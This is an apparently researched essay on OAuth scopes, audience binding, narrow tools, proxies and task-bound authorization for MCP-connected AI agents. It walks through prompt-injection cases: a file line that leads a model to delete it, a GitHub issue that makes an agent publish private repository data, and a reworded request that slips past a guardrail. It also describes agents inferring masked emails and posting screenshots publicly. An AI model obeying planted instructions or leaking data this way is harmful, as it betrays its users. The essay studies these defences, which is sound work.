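A related weakness is token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking that the token was issued for it, then forwards the token to another service. Suppose a user's agent connects to a recipe server and to her company's document server, and both trust the same authorization server. If the document server accepts any valid token from that authorization server, whoever controls the recipe server can use the token the agent presents there to open her documents. With passthrough, the second service may also log the calls under the wrong program's name.

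The Model Context Protocol rules address this with audience binding. The client states which server it wants a token for, and the authorization server, if it supports the feature, marks the token as meant for that server. Each MCP server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. A server that needs to call another service must obtain a separate token and may not forward the one it received.

Audience binding prevents token passthrough. It also limits the damage from the proxy attack, because the attacker's token works only at the proxy. It doesn't prevent that attack, because the proxy issued the token for its own use. Only separate consent for each program prevents it.

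Audience binding does not protect against prompt injection, because the user's own agent presents a token that the authorization server issued for the server the agent is calling.

### A summary that becomes a deletion

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) includes a small example with made-up files. The user's task is to read and summarize `report.txt` without modifying any file. The file contains a line, disguised as a system instruction, that calls for deleting the file. Given this text, Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, produced a call to delete `report.txt` and explained that it was following the system instruction.

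Suppose the same thing happened on a real account, where the user had approved a scope that covers reading and deleting files. Everyone involved would have only part of the picture:

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Her request and the agent's final answer | The planted line, unless she opens the file, and the delete call, unless the program displays it |
| Language model | Her request and the file's text, as one stream | Any reliable sign of who wrote which part |
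| Program that runs the agent | All the text the model received, and the delete call | Which words led to the call |
| Authorization server | The scopes she approved, perhaps weeks ago | Her request, the file's text and the call |
| File server | A valid token, its scopes and the name of the file | Her request |
| Author of the planted line | The line | The token, which the author never needs |

The file server allows the deletion because the token, the scope and the file's owner all pass its checks. OAuth has no field to indicate that the user asked only for a summary. The server's log will show an ordinary deletion by an approved program.

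Hardy's compiler had two authorities and couldn't keep them apart, whereas the agent has one token and receives text from two authors, whom the language model would have to keep apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this makes it a harder problem than the classical one in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

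SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the text only as data. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they only predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training, detectors and special markers around untrusted text can lower the success rate of attacks, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no method will ever eliminate them. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A consent page can fix the proxy, but for the model he recommends reducing the risk and impact of attacks, and not using a model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

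He wants designers to assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the agent can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party supplied the information it is processing. If a stranger wrote `report.txt`, an agent that has read it would have only the stranger's access to the user's files, which is presumably none.

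The rule is simple, but it would block a lot of ordinary work. An agent that has just read an email from the user's landlord would have only the landlord's privileges, so it couldn't send a reply from the user's account. A workable version would need exceptions, and somebody would have to decide which ones are safe.

### One request, four tokens

Hagverdiyev's main experiment measures how much the token matters once a model has been misled. It takes one request from the model and submits the identical request under several kinds of token. Researchers often rerun the whole agent under each defence instead, but a model's output varies between runs. The model might try to delete a file in the first run and only read it in the second, which would make the second defence look better than it is.

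A request q consists of an action, a resource and arguments, and each task t comes with a set of permitted actions and resources. C(q, t) is 1 if the request falls outside that set and 0 if it doesn't. E(q, p) is 1 if the service carries out the request under token policy p. Harmful execution is then

H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) · E(q, p).

Changing the token can change E, and therefore H, but C stays the same because the model has already chosen. Each trial went through these steps:

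1. The model received the user's task and a list of tools, and made a call to fetch the material it needed.
2. It received the material together with a planted instruction.
3. It produced its next request, which the test software recorded.
4. The software submitted that request under each of the four policies, resetting the service to the same state each time.
5. Where the service refused, the model saw the refusal and got one more turn.

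The broad token was valid for the service and the task but did not limit actions or resources. The second policy used a token that listed the permitted actions and resources, such as reading `report.txt`. The third added sender constraint, the protection against stolen tokens. The fourth used the same limits but left the decision to Open Policy Agent, a separate program that evaluates access rules.

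Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios by hand, covering files, calendars, mail and payments. In each area, the planted text is meant to destroy something, disclose something, cause an outside effect such as an email, or gain more access. Hagverdiyev ran five small models on a local machine, testing each one ten times on every scenario.

| Model | Usable decisions | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with any limited token |
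|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of them, and the other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, such as the model naming a calendar that didn't exist. With the limited tokens, the service carried out none of them, and it refused none of the 2,463 requests that the tasks permitted.

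As Hagverdiyev acknowledges, the zeros are expected if the server checks a list correctly. They show that the limit held while the models kept making the same bad requests. The broad-token column is more informative because it shows how often a misled small model does real damage when nothing else blocks it. Those rates are rough, and resampling the scenarios gives a range of 4.2% to 14.2% for Qwen3. They also don't estimate how often attacks succeed in real use, because one researcher invented the scenarios.

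The list of actions and resources had already stopped everything, so sender constraint and the separate policy program had no further effect. Sender constraint wouldn't have helped with the broad token either, since nobody had stolen it.

The limited tokens were also much narrower than the scopes most services offer. An ordinary read-only scope would have protected `report.txt`. In another trial, Gemma's task was to read `inventory.csv`, but a planted instruction led it to try to read `payroll.csv` instead. A read-only scope for the user's files would have allowed this, while the test token blocked it because it covered only `inventory.csv`. The experiment is therefore good evidence for tokens that specify both the resource and the action, and weaker evidence for ordinary scopes.

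Hagverdiyev also supplied the right permissions for every task in advance. In real use, a person or a system has to work them out from a loosely worded request. Cisco's reasoning matcher often failed to do this for tasks that needed three tools.

The experiment also did not test harmful arguments within a permitted action and resource, such as the wrong amount in a payment to Bob. In an early pilot, a model with a limited token repeated a legitimate payment. Preventing that requires a record of earlier calls.

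The five models are tiny by current standards, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Hagverdiyev also tried two larger commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Across 487 valid decisions after reading planted text, neither made a request outside its task, so the tokens had nothing to block. This is encouraging about the models, but the planted instructions were simple and fixed, and a determined attacker would keep rewording them.

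The results don't show whether limited tokens hinder useful work. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but "safely" includes doing nothing further. Hagverdiyev also ran Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks from AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents. With planted text, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs under the broad token and in none of 24 under the limited one. The model completed its task in 5 of the broad-token runs and 6 of the limited-token runs, and in only 9 of 24 runs without an attack. Because it failed most of its tasks even without an attack, the test provides little evidence about how much a narrower token hinders useful work.

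### Private code in public places

On GitHub, where many developers store their code, one account can access both private and public repositories (project folders). Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a typical public repository. An agent that works in both kinds of repository can therefore read a stranger's text, read private files and publish, all with one user's permission.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated such an attack on a test account. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on a public repository. The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the user's private repositories and put it in a proposed change to the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

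The tools worked as designed. Invariant Labs says the flaw isn't in GitHub's server code, so GitHub can't fix it alone by patching the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

The user was allowed to read her private repositories and write to her public one. The harm came from the sequence of calls, which a scope check misses because it evaluates each call separately. Invariant Labs, which sold security software for agents, proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. That would have stopped this leak, but it would also block legitimate tasks that span two repositories, such as updating public documentation after a change to private code. A token like Hagverdiyev's would also have stopped the leak, since reading the public issues doesn't require access to any private repository. But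 for the documentation task, the token would have to cover both repositories, and the same leak could happen.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning its MCP server's tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access keys. This should catch leaked credentials, but it isn't designed to catch private details in ordinary prose, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

A year after the first demonstration, a similar attack worked on a newer GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how researchers at Noma Security posted an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The workflow could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and post public comments. When the issue was assigned, the agent fetched a file from a private repository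 and published it in a comment, although no employee had typed a request to it.

Noma used its own repositories, so nobody lost real data. The product had a guardrail against this kind of instruction, but a small change of wording got past it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames that failure and a workflow with too many permissions, and notes that GitHub's guidance already recommended granting only the minimum. That seems fair, because a workflow that answers issues in one repository usually doesn't need to read the others. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma proposed a warning in the documentation rather than a code fix, and GitHub had not added the warning when the article appeared.

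The largest documented leak involved no attacker. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found the screenshots in more than 900 repositories, posted from the accounts of developers at over 300 organisations. Developers had asked coding agents to prove that interface changes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through the browser, but the agents work from the command line, so some put their screenshots in public repositories instead. One agent at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees published a utility company's billing records.

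In 93% of cases the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. The manufacturer's agent ran on an employee's laptop and used a personal account outside the company's GitHub organisation, and the security team didn't notice. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the trick as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing in these cases, because the agents were carrying out their users' requests. The developers were allowed to create public repositories, so GitHub let their agents do it. A token limited to the repository under review would have prevented the agent from creating a new one, and the agent would have had to report that it couldn't attach the screenshots.

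## Are coarse scopes enough when the tools are well designed?

Some identity specialists would blame leaks like these on careless tools and servers, and would keep OAuth's scopes coarse. They would argue that scopes were only meant to set an outer limit, and that the resource server should make the detailed decision because it has the current data. They would add that a narrow tool rules out most dangerous calls before any token is checked, and that people can only understand a consent screen if it lists few scopes.

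### Who decides inside the limit

Vittorio Bertocci argued in Auth0's *On The Nature of OAuth2's Scopes* (2018) that scopes "always limit what an app can do on behalf of a user" and never add to it. A scope for reading mail, for example, names only a type of resource, so the service still has to check whose inbox a call concerns.

A company could instead put the whole decision into the token by issuing a separate token for each document. Bertocci thinks this is rarely practical. Even a mid-sized business can have millions of documents, and a program that draws thumbnails for one folder would need a token for every file in it. The authorization server would also have to track every document that anyone creates, deletes or shares. Operating systems don't attempt this even within one company's network. The machine that holds a file, rather than the server that signs people in, keeps the list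 of who may open it and checks that list when somebody opens the file.

He also warns that developers who come to think of a scope as the complete permission will stop checking whose inbox a call concerns, which will make their servers too permissive with ordinary tokens.

These are good reasons to keep detailed rules out of scopes, and Atlassian's trouble with 177 scopes is further evidence for doing so. But Bertocci was answering developers who used scopes to grant permissions that the user didn't have. Checking each call against the user's rights doesn't stop a calendar agent from moving the wrong meeting if the meeting is the user's own.

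*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to agents. In this Internet-Draft, the resource server reads the identities of the user and the agent from the token and combines them with the company's own authorization systems. The draft proposes no new protocol. As Jeff Lombardo of AWS puts it in *Assembly Required*, "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." The draft's six authors work at companies that include AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and an IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own successor.

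The draft is less reassuring about scopes than that slogan suggests. It says an access token usually works for many transactions and so has "broader scope than needed to complete any specific transaction". It calls for agents to request only the minimum scopes for a task, and expects each agent to work out what access its task requires before it asks. The draft treats how to do this as "out of scope", but it is most of the problem for the auditors' Thursday.

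In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) also has the MCP server apply its own rules to each call. She makes the software around the agent responsible for checking that the user still wants an action, because OAuth records consent only once.

Critics of coarse scopes recommend much the same arrangement. NHIMG's *OAuth scopes are not enough for secure MCP authorization* advises using scopes as a coarse layer and having the server decide whether to allow each call, because people change jobs and projects end while a token's scopes stay fixed. Both sides therefore want the detailed check on the server, but they disagree about whether the server has enough information about the task to make that check useful.

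The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have not settled this question. The charter of its Authorization Interest Group still lists for discussion "whether and how" servers should advertise scopes for single tools or resources, along with forms of permission more detailed than scope strings.

### One scope, two designs

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers signed-in customers, and the agent's token has a single scope, `support`. A customer writes that the kettle in order 1042 arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back.

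In one design, the agent has a general database tool, `run_query(command)`. It runs any command the model writes, under a database account that can read and change every table. The payment system pays out every refund in the refunds table.

In the other design, the agent has `refund_order(order_id)`, and the shop's server does the rest:

1. It takes the customer's identity from her sign-in, which the model's output can't change.
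2. It looks up the order, and refuses if the order belongs to someone else, is more than 30 days old, or already has a refund.
3. It reads the amount from the payment record.
4. It refuses if the refund would take the day's total above $200 for this customer or $5,000 for the whole shop.
5. It sends the money back to the card that paid.

The two designs permit these calls:

| Call | `run_query` | `refund_order` |
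|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 for order 1042 | Yes | Yes |
| Refund order 1042 a second time | Yes | No, the server finds the first refund |
| Refund $4,000 for order 1042 | Yes | No, the tool takes no amount |
| Send the refund to a different card | Yes | No, the server uses the card that paid |
| Refund another customer's order | Yes | No, the order isn't hers |
| Refund her other recent orders, which arrived intact | Yes | Yes, up to $200 a day |
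| Read every customer's address | Yes | No |
| Delete the order history | Yes | No |

If the customer has placed six orders in the past 30 days, the task needs one call and `refund_order` permits six. At worst, the shop gives $200 to a real customer. With `run_query`, the access beyond what the task needs has no useful upper bound. The token and scope are the same in both designs, so all the protection comes from the tool and the server behind it.

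A finer scope could not easily replace the server's check on the amount, because nobody knows the amount at consent either. The server can look it up when the call is made.

The design depends on where the customer's identity comes from. If the tool were `refund_order(customer_id, order_id)` and the model supplied both values, a manipulated agent could submit another customer's ID and the ID of one of that customer's orders. The check would pass because it would confirm only that the two IDs match.

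A narrow tool also does only what its designer foresaw. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a support agent that might read tickets, issue partial refunds, open internal escalation tickets and post an update to a chat channel in one task. `refund_order` takes no amount, so it can't give a customer $10 back for a scratched $40 kettle that she has agreed to keep. The shop could add an amount to the tool and cap it at the price she paid. The agent could then refund $40 instead of the agreed $10, so the shop would overpay by at most $30 on that order.

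A shop can cover its support desk with a dozen such tools because the desk does a dozen kinds of work. The calendar agent's tasks are harder to cover this way. A tool that only moves meetings the user organises in the next two weeks would prevent the agent from deleting her calendar or reading last year's. It would still have to accept any of those meetings, because nobody knows in advance which ones the auditors' visit will displace. That may be good enough for a calendar, where someone can move a meeting back, but less so for payments, which are harder to reverse.

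The shop's single scope does keep consent simple. An administrator who connects the agent reads and understands one line, perhaps "handle support requests". But she would read the same line whether the scope allowed capped refunds or access to the whole database, so she learns little about the risk from it. With per-tool scopes, she would at least see `refund_order`, though not its cap.

### A check between the agent and the service

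A company that can't rewrite a service can put the server's checks in front of it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe and test such a design, which they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. The four authors work for the software company Redpanda, which runs a fuller version in production, so they were testing their own idea. Their prototype is a proxy that handles each call as follows:

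1. The platform that runs the agent tells the proxy which agent is calling. The agent can't set or change this.
2. A connector, written for one particular service, translates the call into an action, a resource, and the records and fields involved.
3. The proxy applies the rules of whoever owns the data, then any rules for this agent. It denies the call, holds it for a decision by somebody outside the agent, or permits it.
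4. If it permits the call, it may first narrow it, for example by adding a condition to a search or capping the number of results.
5. The service carries out the call using a credential that the agent never sees.
6. The proxy removes records and fields that the agent shouldn't have, masks things like passwords inside the remaining text, and passes the rest to the model.

For instance, the owner's rules may let agents list Jira issues and see certain fields, while one agent's rules limit it to its own team's issues and 100 results. The proxy then combines the search conditions, applies the lower result limit, and shows only the fields both sets of rules allow.

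Let K be the calls that the service's credential permits, O the calls that the data owner's rules permit, and P the calls that remain after the agent's own rules are applied. The proxy guarantees that P ⊆ O and that every call carried out lies in K ∩ P. Millstone and colleagues prove that P ⊆ O under stated conditions, so an agent's builder can restrict the agent further but can't restore access that the owner withheld. This is the "outer limit" view in set notation, with the credential's scopes setting only K. The proof assumes that the connector translates every call correctly and that no call can bypass the proxy.

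To test the prototype, Millstone and colleagues built imitations of Jira and of ServiceNow, a system companies use to track support requests. They wrote 71 tasks and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some agents had no special instructions, some had six data-handling rules in their prompt, and some had those rules plus the proxy. With some further variants and three runs of everything, the experiment had 3,621 trials. In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker who could rephrase its requests for up to 15 turns.

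A security failure meant that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect. A language model judged whether the agent had completed its task.

| Outcome, all four models | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt, plus proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
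| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work done without a leak | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With rules in the prompt, agents mostly kept protected values out of their answers, but they had already read those values, and they still made most of the forbidden changes. A second model that reviewed each answer did no better on security, with a 58.6% failure rate on Sonnet, because the review happened only after the tool calls had gone through.

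Many of the 71 tasks are variations on the same scenario. When Millstone and colleagues gave each family of scenarios equal weight, the proxy's advantage over the prompt rules shrank from 57 percentage points to 41 (95% confidence interval 28 to 55), which is still very large. The attacker succeeded in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and in 2 of 227 with it.

As with Hagverdiyev's limited tokens, the near-zero rates mainly confirm that a correct check blocks what it was written to block. The more useful result is how much checking it took. On Sonnet, the prompt rules alone prevented a security failure in about 38% of trials. Adding controls on which calls and records to allow raised this to 46.7%. Hiding sensitive fields then raised it to 69.4%, masking whole values and restricting what the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets within ordinary text raised it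 to 100%. A server that checks only whether the user may open a record, as in Bertocci's inbox example, would have stopped few of these failures. The tasks were chosen to include such cases, so the proportions will differ elsewhere, but support tickets with passwords pasted into them are fairly common.

The proxy also stopped agents from finishing some jobs. The rules required it to deny or hold the requested action in 12 of the 71 tasks, and no agent behind the proxy fulfilled any of these. If the agents with only prompt rules fulfilled them at their average rate, these tasks account for about 13 points of the 18-point drop in fulfilment. The rest of the drop was probably a real loss of usefulness. Only five tasks involved calls that should have passed through unchanged, so the experiment can't show how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

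Such a design can fail without anyone noticing. In 116 trials, an imitation service mishandled the conditions that the proxy had added to a search, and in 65 of them the search became broader than it should have been. Leaving those trials out barely changes the result (40.5 points instead of 41.2), but a real connector could make the same mistake with nobody checking.

The proxy applies the same rules to a registered agent whatever the user requests. If an agent's job is to summarise issues from one engineering project, a rule can confine it to that project. But if its user asks about a different project every day, the rule has to cover them all, so the agent can access the others while it works on one. Well-designed tools and servers can therefore limit an agent to its job. For a support desk or a weekly report, that may be nearly the same as limiting it to its current task.

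### Tools that can do almost anything

`refund_order` is safe because it does so little. Coding agents, however, usually have a shell tool that runs whatever command the model writes, including one that starts a program the model just wrote. A list of approved commands doesn't help much, because an agent allowed to run Python can use it to do whatever the list leaves out. A proxy like Redpanda's doesn't help either, because a connector can't translate an arbitrary program into an action and a resource.

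Defenders of coarse scopes can reply that the agent should run its shell inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains one project's files and can reach only listed network addresses. The shell is still general-purpose, but it can do much less damage. This works well for files on the user's computer, and it removes most of the ambient authority that grith complained about.

Limiting which addresses an agent can reach works less well for services the agent needs. The agents that leaked 13,000 screenshots put them on GitHub, which any coding sandbox has to allow. So with a general tool, the OAuth grant has to limit what the agent can do.

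An agent that works in the user's own browser is a harder case, because it often needs no OAuth token at all. It clicks on pages where she has already signed in, and each site treats the clicks as hers, so scopes, coarse or fine, don't limit what it does. The agent can have a separate browser profile that is signed in only to the sites it needs, but on those sites it can still do everything she can. The only remaining protection is the site's own, such as a bank asking her to confirm each payment on her phone.

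### Tools that someone else writes

The shop designed `refund_order` itself, but it probably keeps its customer records with another company, and that company decides which tools its MCP server offers. If the only way to correct a phone number is `update_record(type, id, fields)`, the agent can change any field of any record its token can access.

The same holds for step-up authorization. Curity's *MCP Authorization Isn’t Enough For AI Agents* points out that the MCP server, not the user, determines which operations count as high-privilege. It adds that an organisation can't use scopes, step-up or approval prompts inside the agent to enforce one policy across all the agents its employees run. Curity sells an alternative, but both observations follow from how MCP works.

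A proxy lets a company add its own rules to tools it can't change, but somebody has to write a connector for each service and keep it up to date. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234 (13%) declared the structure of their results. For the others, a proxy can't identify in advance which part of a response is a home address. It also has to block anything it has no description of, so a tool the vendor adds won't work until somebody has described it.

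A large company can run its own proxy. Someone who connects an agent to her own mailbox has nobody to run one for her, so she depends on the controls that the makers of the agent and the mail service have built. The scopes on the consent screen may be the only limit she can set herself.

### Harm from permitted calls

Each refund in the shop example passes the server's checks on its own, but many small refunds can add up to a large loss, which is why the daily caps exist. However, twenty-five fraudulent accounts could claim $200 each and use up the shop's $5,000 daily cap in a morning, and honest customers would then have to wait for a person to handle their refunds.

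What an agent can learn by combining pieces of information is harder to count. Across the 1,065 trials in which Redpanda's proxy used all its protections, four final answers contained an exact email address that the proxy had hidden. The agents could see the person's name and the company's address format, and they worked out the address from those, in some cases while explaining why they couldn't disclose it. The proxy itself had not leaked any of the four.

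In another trial, the agent searched the hidden address field. A search for "@partner" matched two records, and searches for "yara" and "singh" matched one each. The proxy kept every address out of the results, but the service had compared the search terms with the real addresses, so the counts revealed parts of them. Database researchers described this kind of attack in 1979.

A defender can reply that servers should keep track of earlier calls. They could round counts, refuse to answer about very small groups, or limit each agent's searches. Millstone and colleagues suggest these defences but tested none of them, and their prototype doesn't enforce rules about running totals. They warn that a simple ban on searching hidden fields would break legitimate rules, such as one that shows an employee only the records assigned to her. They say Amazon's AgentCore Policy, a similar product, better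 supports rules about earlier events.

A server can keep track only of the calls it receives. In the GitHub attacks, the private file and the public comment were on one service, which could in principle have connected them. But if an agent reads a salary in the payroll system and posts it in a chat channel, the payroll server logs an ordinary read and the chat server logs an ordinary message. Preventing this requires a component that handles both calls, such as a single proxy for all the agent's tools. Without one, an agent that reads private data and strangers' text should have no way to send anything out. Millstone and colleagues take this advice from Willison. It is sound, but it would rule out the support agent, which must read customers' messages, look up their orders and reply.

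### A stolen token without the tools

A narrow tool protects a service only if callers have to use it. Suppose `refund_order` is a function in the agent's own program, which checks the order and then calls the shop's general order system with the `support` token. The check limits the agent, but a thief with the token can call the order system directly and make every call in the `run_query` column. The thieves who took Drift's tokens used them to access Salesforce directly, without going through Drift's chat assistant.

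The reply is to put the checks in the server and have the order system accept `support` tokens only from that server. A thief could then only request refunds, and if each token is tied to one customer, only that customer's refunds, up to $200 a day. Dissanayaka recommends audience binding and short-lived tokens as further limits on a stolen copy. Kasselman and colleagues would also bar the language model from accessing credentials, because text the agent reads could trick the model into revealing them.

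With these precautions, the reply is convincing for the shop's own agent. But a proxy that guards many services has to hold credentials for all of them, so every agent's narrow access depends on a component with broad access. Like the attacker who broke into Drift, someone who broke into the proxy would have tokens for hundreds of accounts and no narrow tools in the way. Only K, the footprint of the credentials themselves, would still limit what the attacker could do. A company that runs such a proxy therefore still has a reason to give it the narrowest scopes each service offers.

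## Can permission be tied to a task whose steps are not known in advance?

Well-designed tools can limit an agent to its job, such as answering support requests. To limit it to the task its user has just set, someone has to describe that task in the grant in a form that a service can check.

### What the grant would have to contain

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that proposes no protocol, compares what agents need with what OAuth offers. In its main example, Alice tells her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant checks her calendar and the weather, looks for parks, and on Tuesday afternoon asks for permission to book a spot. The consent screen lists `parks.book` and `calendar.write` but doesn't mention the picnic. Alice wants to know which park it is and what it costs, but she can only allow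 or refuse.

If she had approved `parks.book` months earlier, she would see no screen at all, and the assistant could book any park without anyone approving that booking. Chen and colleagues call this silent execution within a valid grant. Their examples suggest that a grant that fits a task needs at least four things:

| What the grant needs | In the examples | What an ordinary grant holds |
|---|---|---|
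| Arguments and limits | A spot in Sunnyvale Park on Saturday for $25 | `parks.book`, for any park, date and price |
| Purpose | The picnic that Alice asked for on Monday | Nothing |
| End point | The assistant has booked the spot, or Alice calls the picnic off | At most an expiry time unrelated to the picnic |
| Chain of delegation | A travel agent passes flight booking to a second agent, which passes payment to a third | The program that holds the token |

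Ending an agent's permissions when its task ends is hard because OAuth has a standard way to revoke one token, but no standard command to revoke everything the agent obtained for the picnic. A developer who wants to do that has to keep a private record of which tokens belong to which task. In the chain of agents, the bank can confirm that the payment agent's token is valid, but it has no standard way to confirm that the chain began with the user.

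For a high-impact or irreversible action, Chen and colleagues also want the user to approve the exact details and the service to verify that approval before acting. Alice can approve Sunnyvale Park at $25 only because the assistant has finished searching, so the grant on Monday could not have named the park.

### Working out the expected calls from the request

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, needs no list of permissions from the user. Each service reads her request and works out which calls it should expect. Suppose she types "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", and the balance is $400:

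1. She signs the text, so the agent can't alter it. The agent's side sends it to Citi and Chase, with descriptions of the available tools.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the Citi balance, divides it by four and transfers the result. The bank never runs it.
3. Ordinary code at Chase extracts the part that determines the call Chase will receive: a transfer from her Chase account to her Citi account of `Citi.getBalance(user) / 4`. Sharma and colleagues call this a natural-language slice.
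4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 400 in an envelope, a signed record that pairs the value with its origin, `Citi.getBalance(user)`.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi and attaches the envelope.
6. Chase checks Citi's signature, puts 400 into its formula, gets 400 / 4 = 100, and compares this with the amount requested. The recipient matches too, so Chase makes the payment.

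If planted text leads the agent to request $101, or $100 for somebody else, Chase finds the mismatch and asks the user about that exact payment. The agent can't claim a balance of $4,000 because it can't forge Citi's signature. If the request had begun "if my balance is over $1,000", the slice would include that condition, and Chase would stop even the $100 payment.

The user approves one sentence and never has to check intermediate figures. Sharma and colleagues compare this to an escrow company handling a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the inspector, lender and seller each carry out the steps it implies without asking the buyer again.

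### How far the test results go

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. Most came from AgentDojo, a public test environment, but they wrote the shopping tasks themselves. They used two versions of the tasks, the original and a refined one in which they filled in whatever the original wording left open.

| | Refined wording | Original wording |
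|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a question to the user | 100 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Adversarial calls blocked | 634 of 634 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" means the service asks the user, because PAuth never refuses a call on its own. The results were the same on OpenClaw, a separate agent program, where each group of tools ran on its own server. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 in model fees, depending on the model and the kind of task.

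Refining the tasks contributed a lot to the perfect score on them. One original task asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack, the workplace chat service. The refined version names the channels "general" and "random". The score of 71 on the original tasks is a better guide to how the agent would handle requests as people word them, but it may still be too high, since Sharma and colleagues describe their tasks as mostly unambiguous.

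None of the 634 adversarial calls repeats a permitted call. The check, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, compares each call with the rules but does not count calls, so a second $100 payment with the same envelope would apparently pass. They leave protection against replayed calls to the servers. In Hagverdiyev's pilot, a model repeated a legitimate payment, which suggests that this gap matters.

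Everything after step 2 is ordinary code, so the security rests on the bank's model translating the request correctly. GPT-4.1 did this for all the tasks, three other models did it for some of them, and two of the researchers read every slice and found no errors. Yet two of the slices they print are questionable. In one task, the user has moved and gives her new landlord's account number and the new rent. The resulting rule lets the agent change only a standing order that already pays the new landlord. On a natural reading the order still pays the old one, so the rule would match nothing and the bank would have to ask her. (The test data may already have contained the new account, since the refined tasks all passed.)

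The same user wants to refund 10.00 that a friend has just sent her. The rule sends the money to whoever made the first incoming payment of 10.00 on the bank's list, without checking that this person is the friend. A stranger whose payment was listed first would only get their own 10.00 back, but the friend would go unpaid and the refund would still pass the bank's check.

Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are mostly harmless, because a wrong rule is far more likely to block a legitimate call than to match an attacker's account number by chance. This argument is persuasive when the rule contains a fixed account number, but weaker for a rule like the one for refunds, where the recipient comes from a list that outsiders can add to.

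They also write that nobody can inject instructions into the bank's model, because it has no access to outside data. But the model reads the user's request alongside tool descriptions from every connected server, and these descriptions arrive through a proxy that PAuth doesn't trust. If they include free text, as MCP's do, a hostile server could put an instruction there. A bank could reduce this risk by accepting only descriptions it has reviewed.

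PAuth also reduces the user's privacy, because in the implementation every connected server receives the full text of the request. If a user adds "and email the figure to my divorce lawyer", both banks learn about the lawyer. Sharma and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since a server can't compare a call with a task it hasn't received.

### Turning the user's limits into rules

A user can also state limits instead of a task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two tokens to OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard, so that a service can know whose agent is calling. The first token describes the agent. The user signs the second, a delegation token, which refers to both her identity and the agent's. It can also include an expiry time, a summary of the goal and the limits on what the agent may do.

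Resource scoping lists the files and services an agent may use, while task scoping lists the actions or workflows it may carry out. Formal rule languages suit resources well, since a folder is either on the list or not. They suit tasks badly when the tasks are open-ended or hard to describe as a set of operations. Plain language suits tasks better, but people and models can interpret a term like "sensitive data" in several ways.

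South and colleagues therefore combine natural-language instructions with formal rules. The user writes, for example, that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. A language model turns this into formal rules that allow access to the projectAlpha directories and deny access to `financials2023`. The user reviews, corrects and approves the rules, and ordinary code then enforces them even if the agent is misled.

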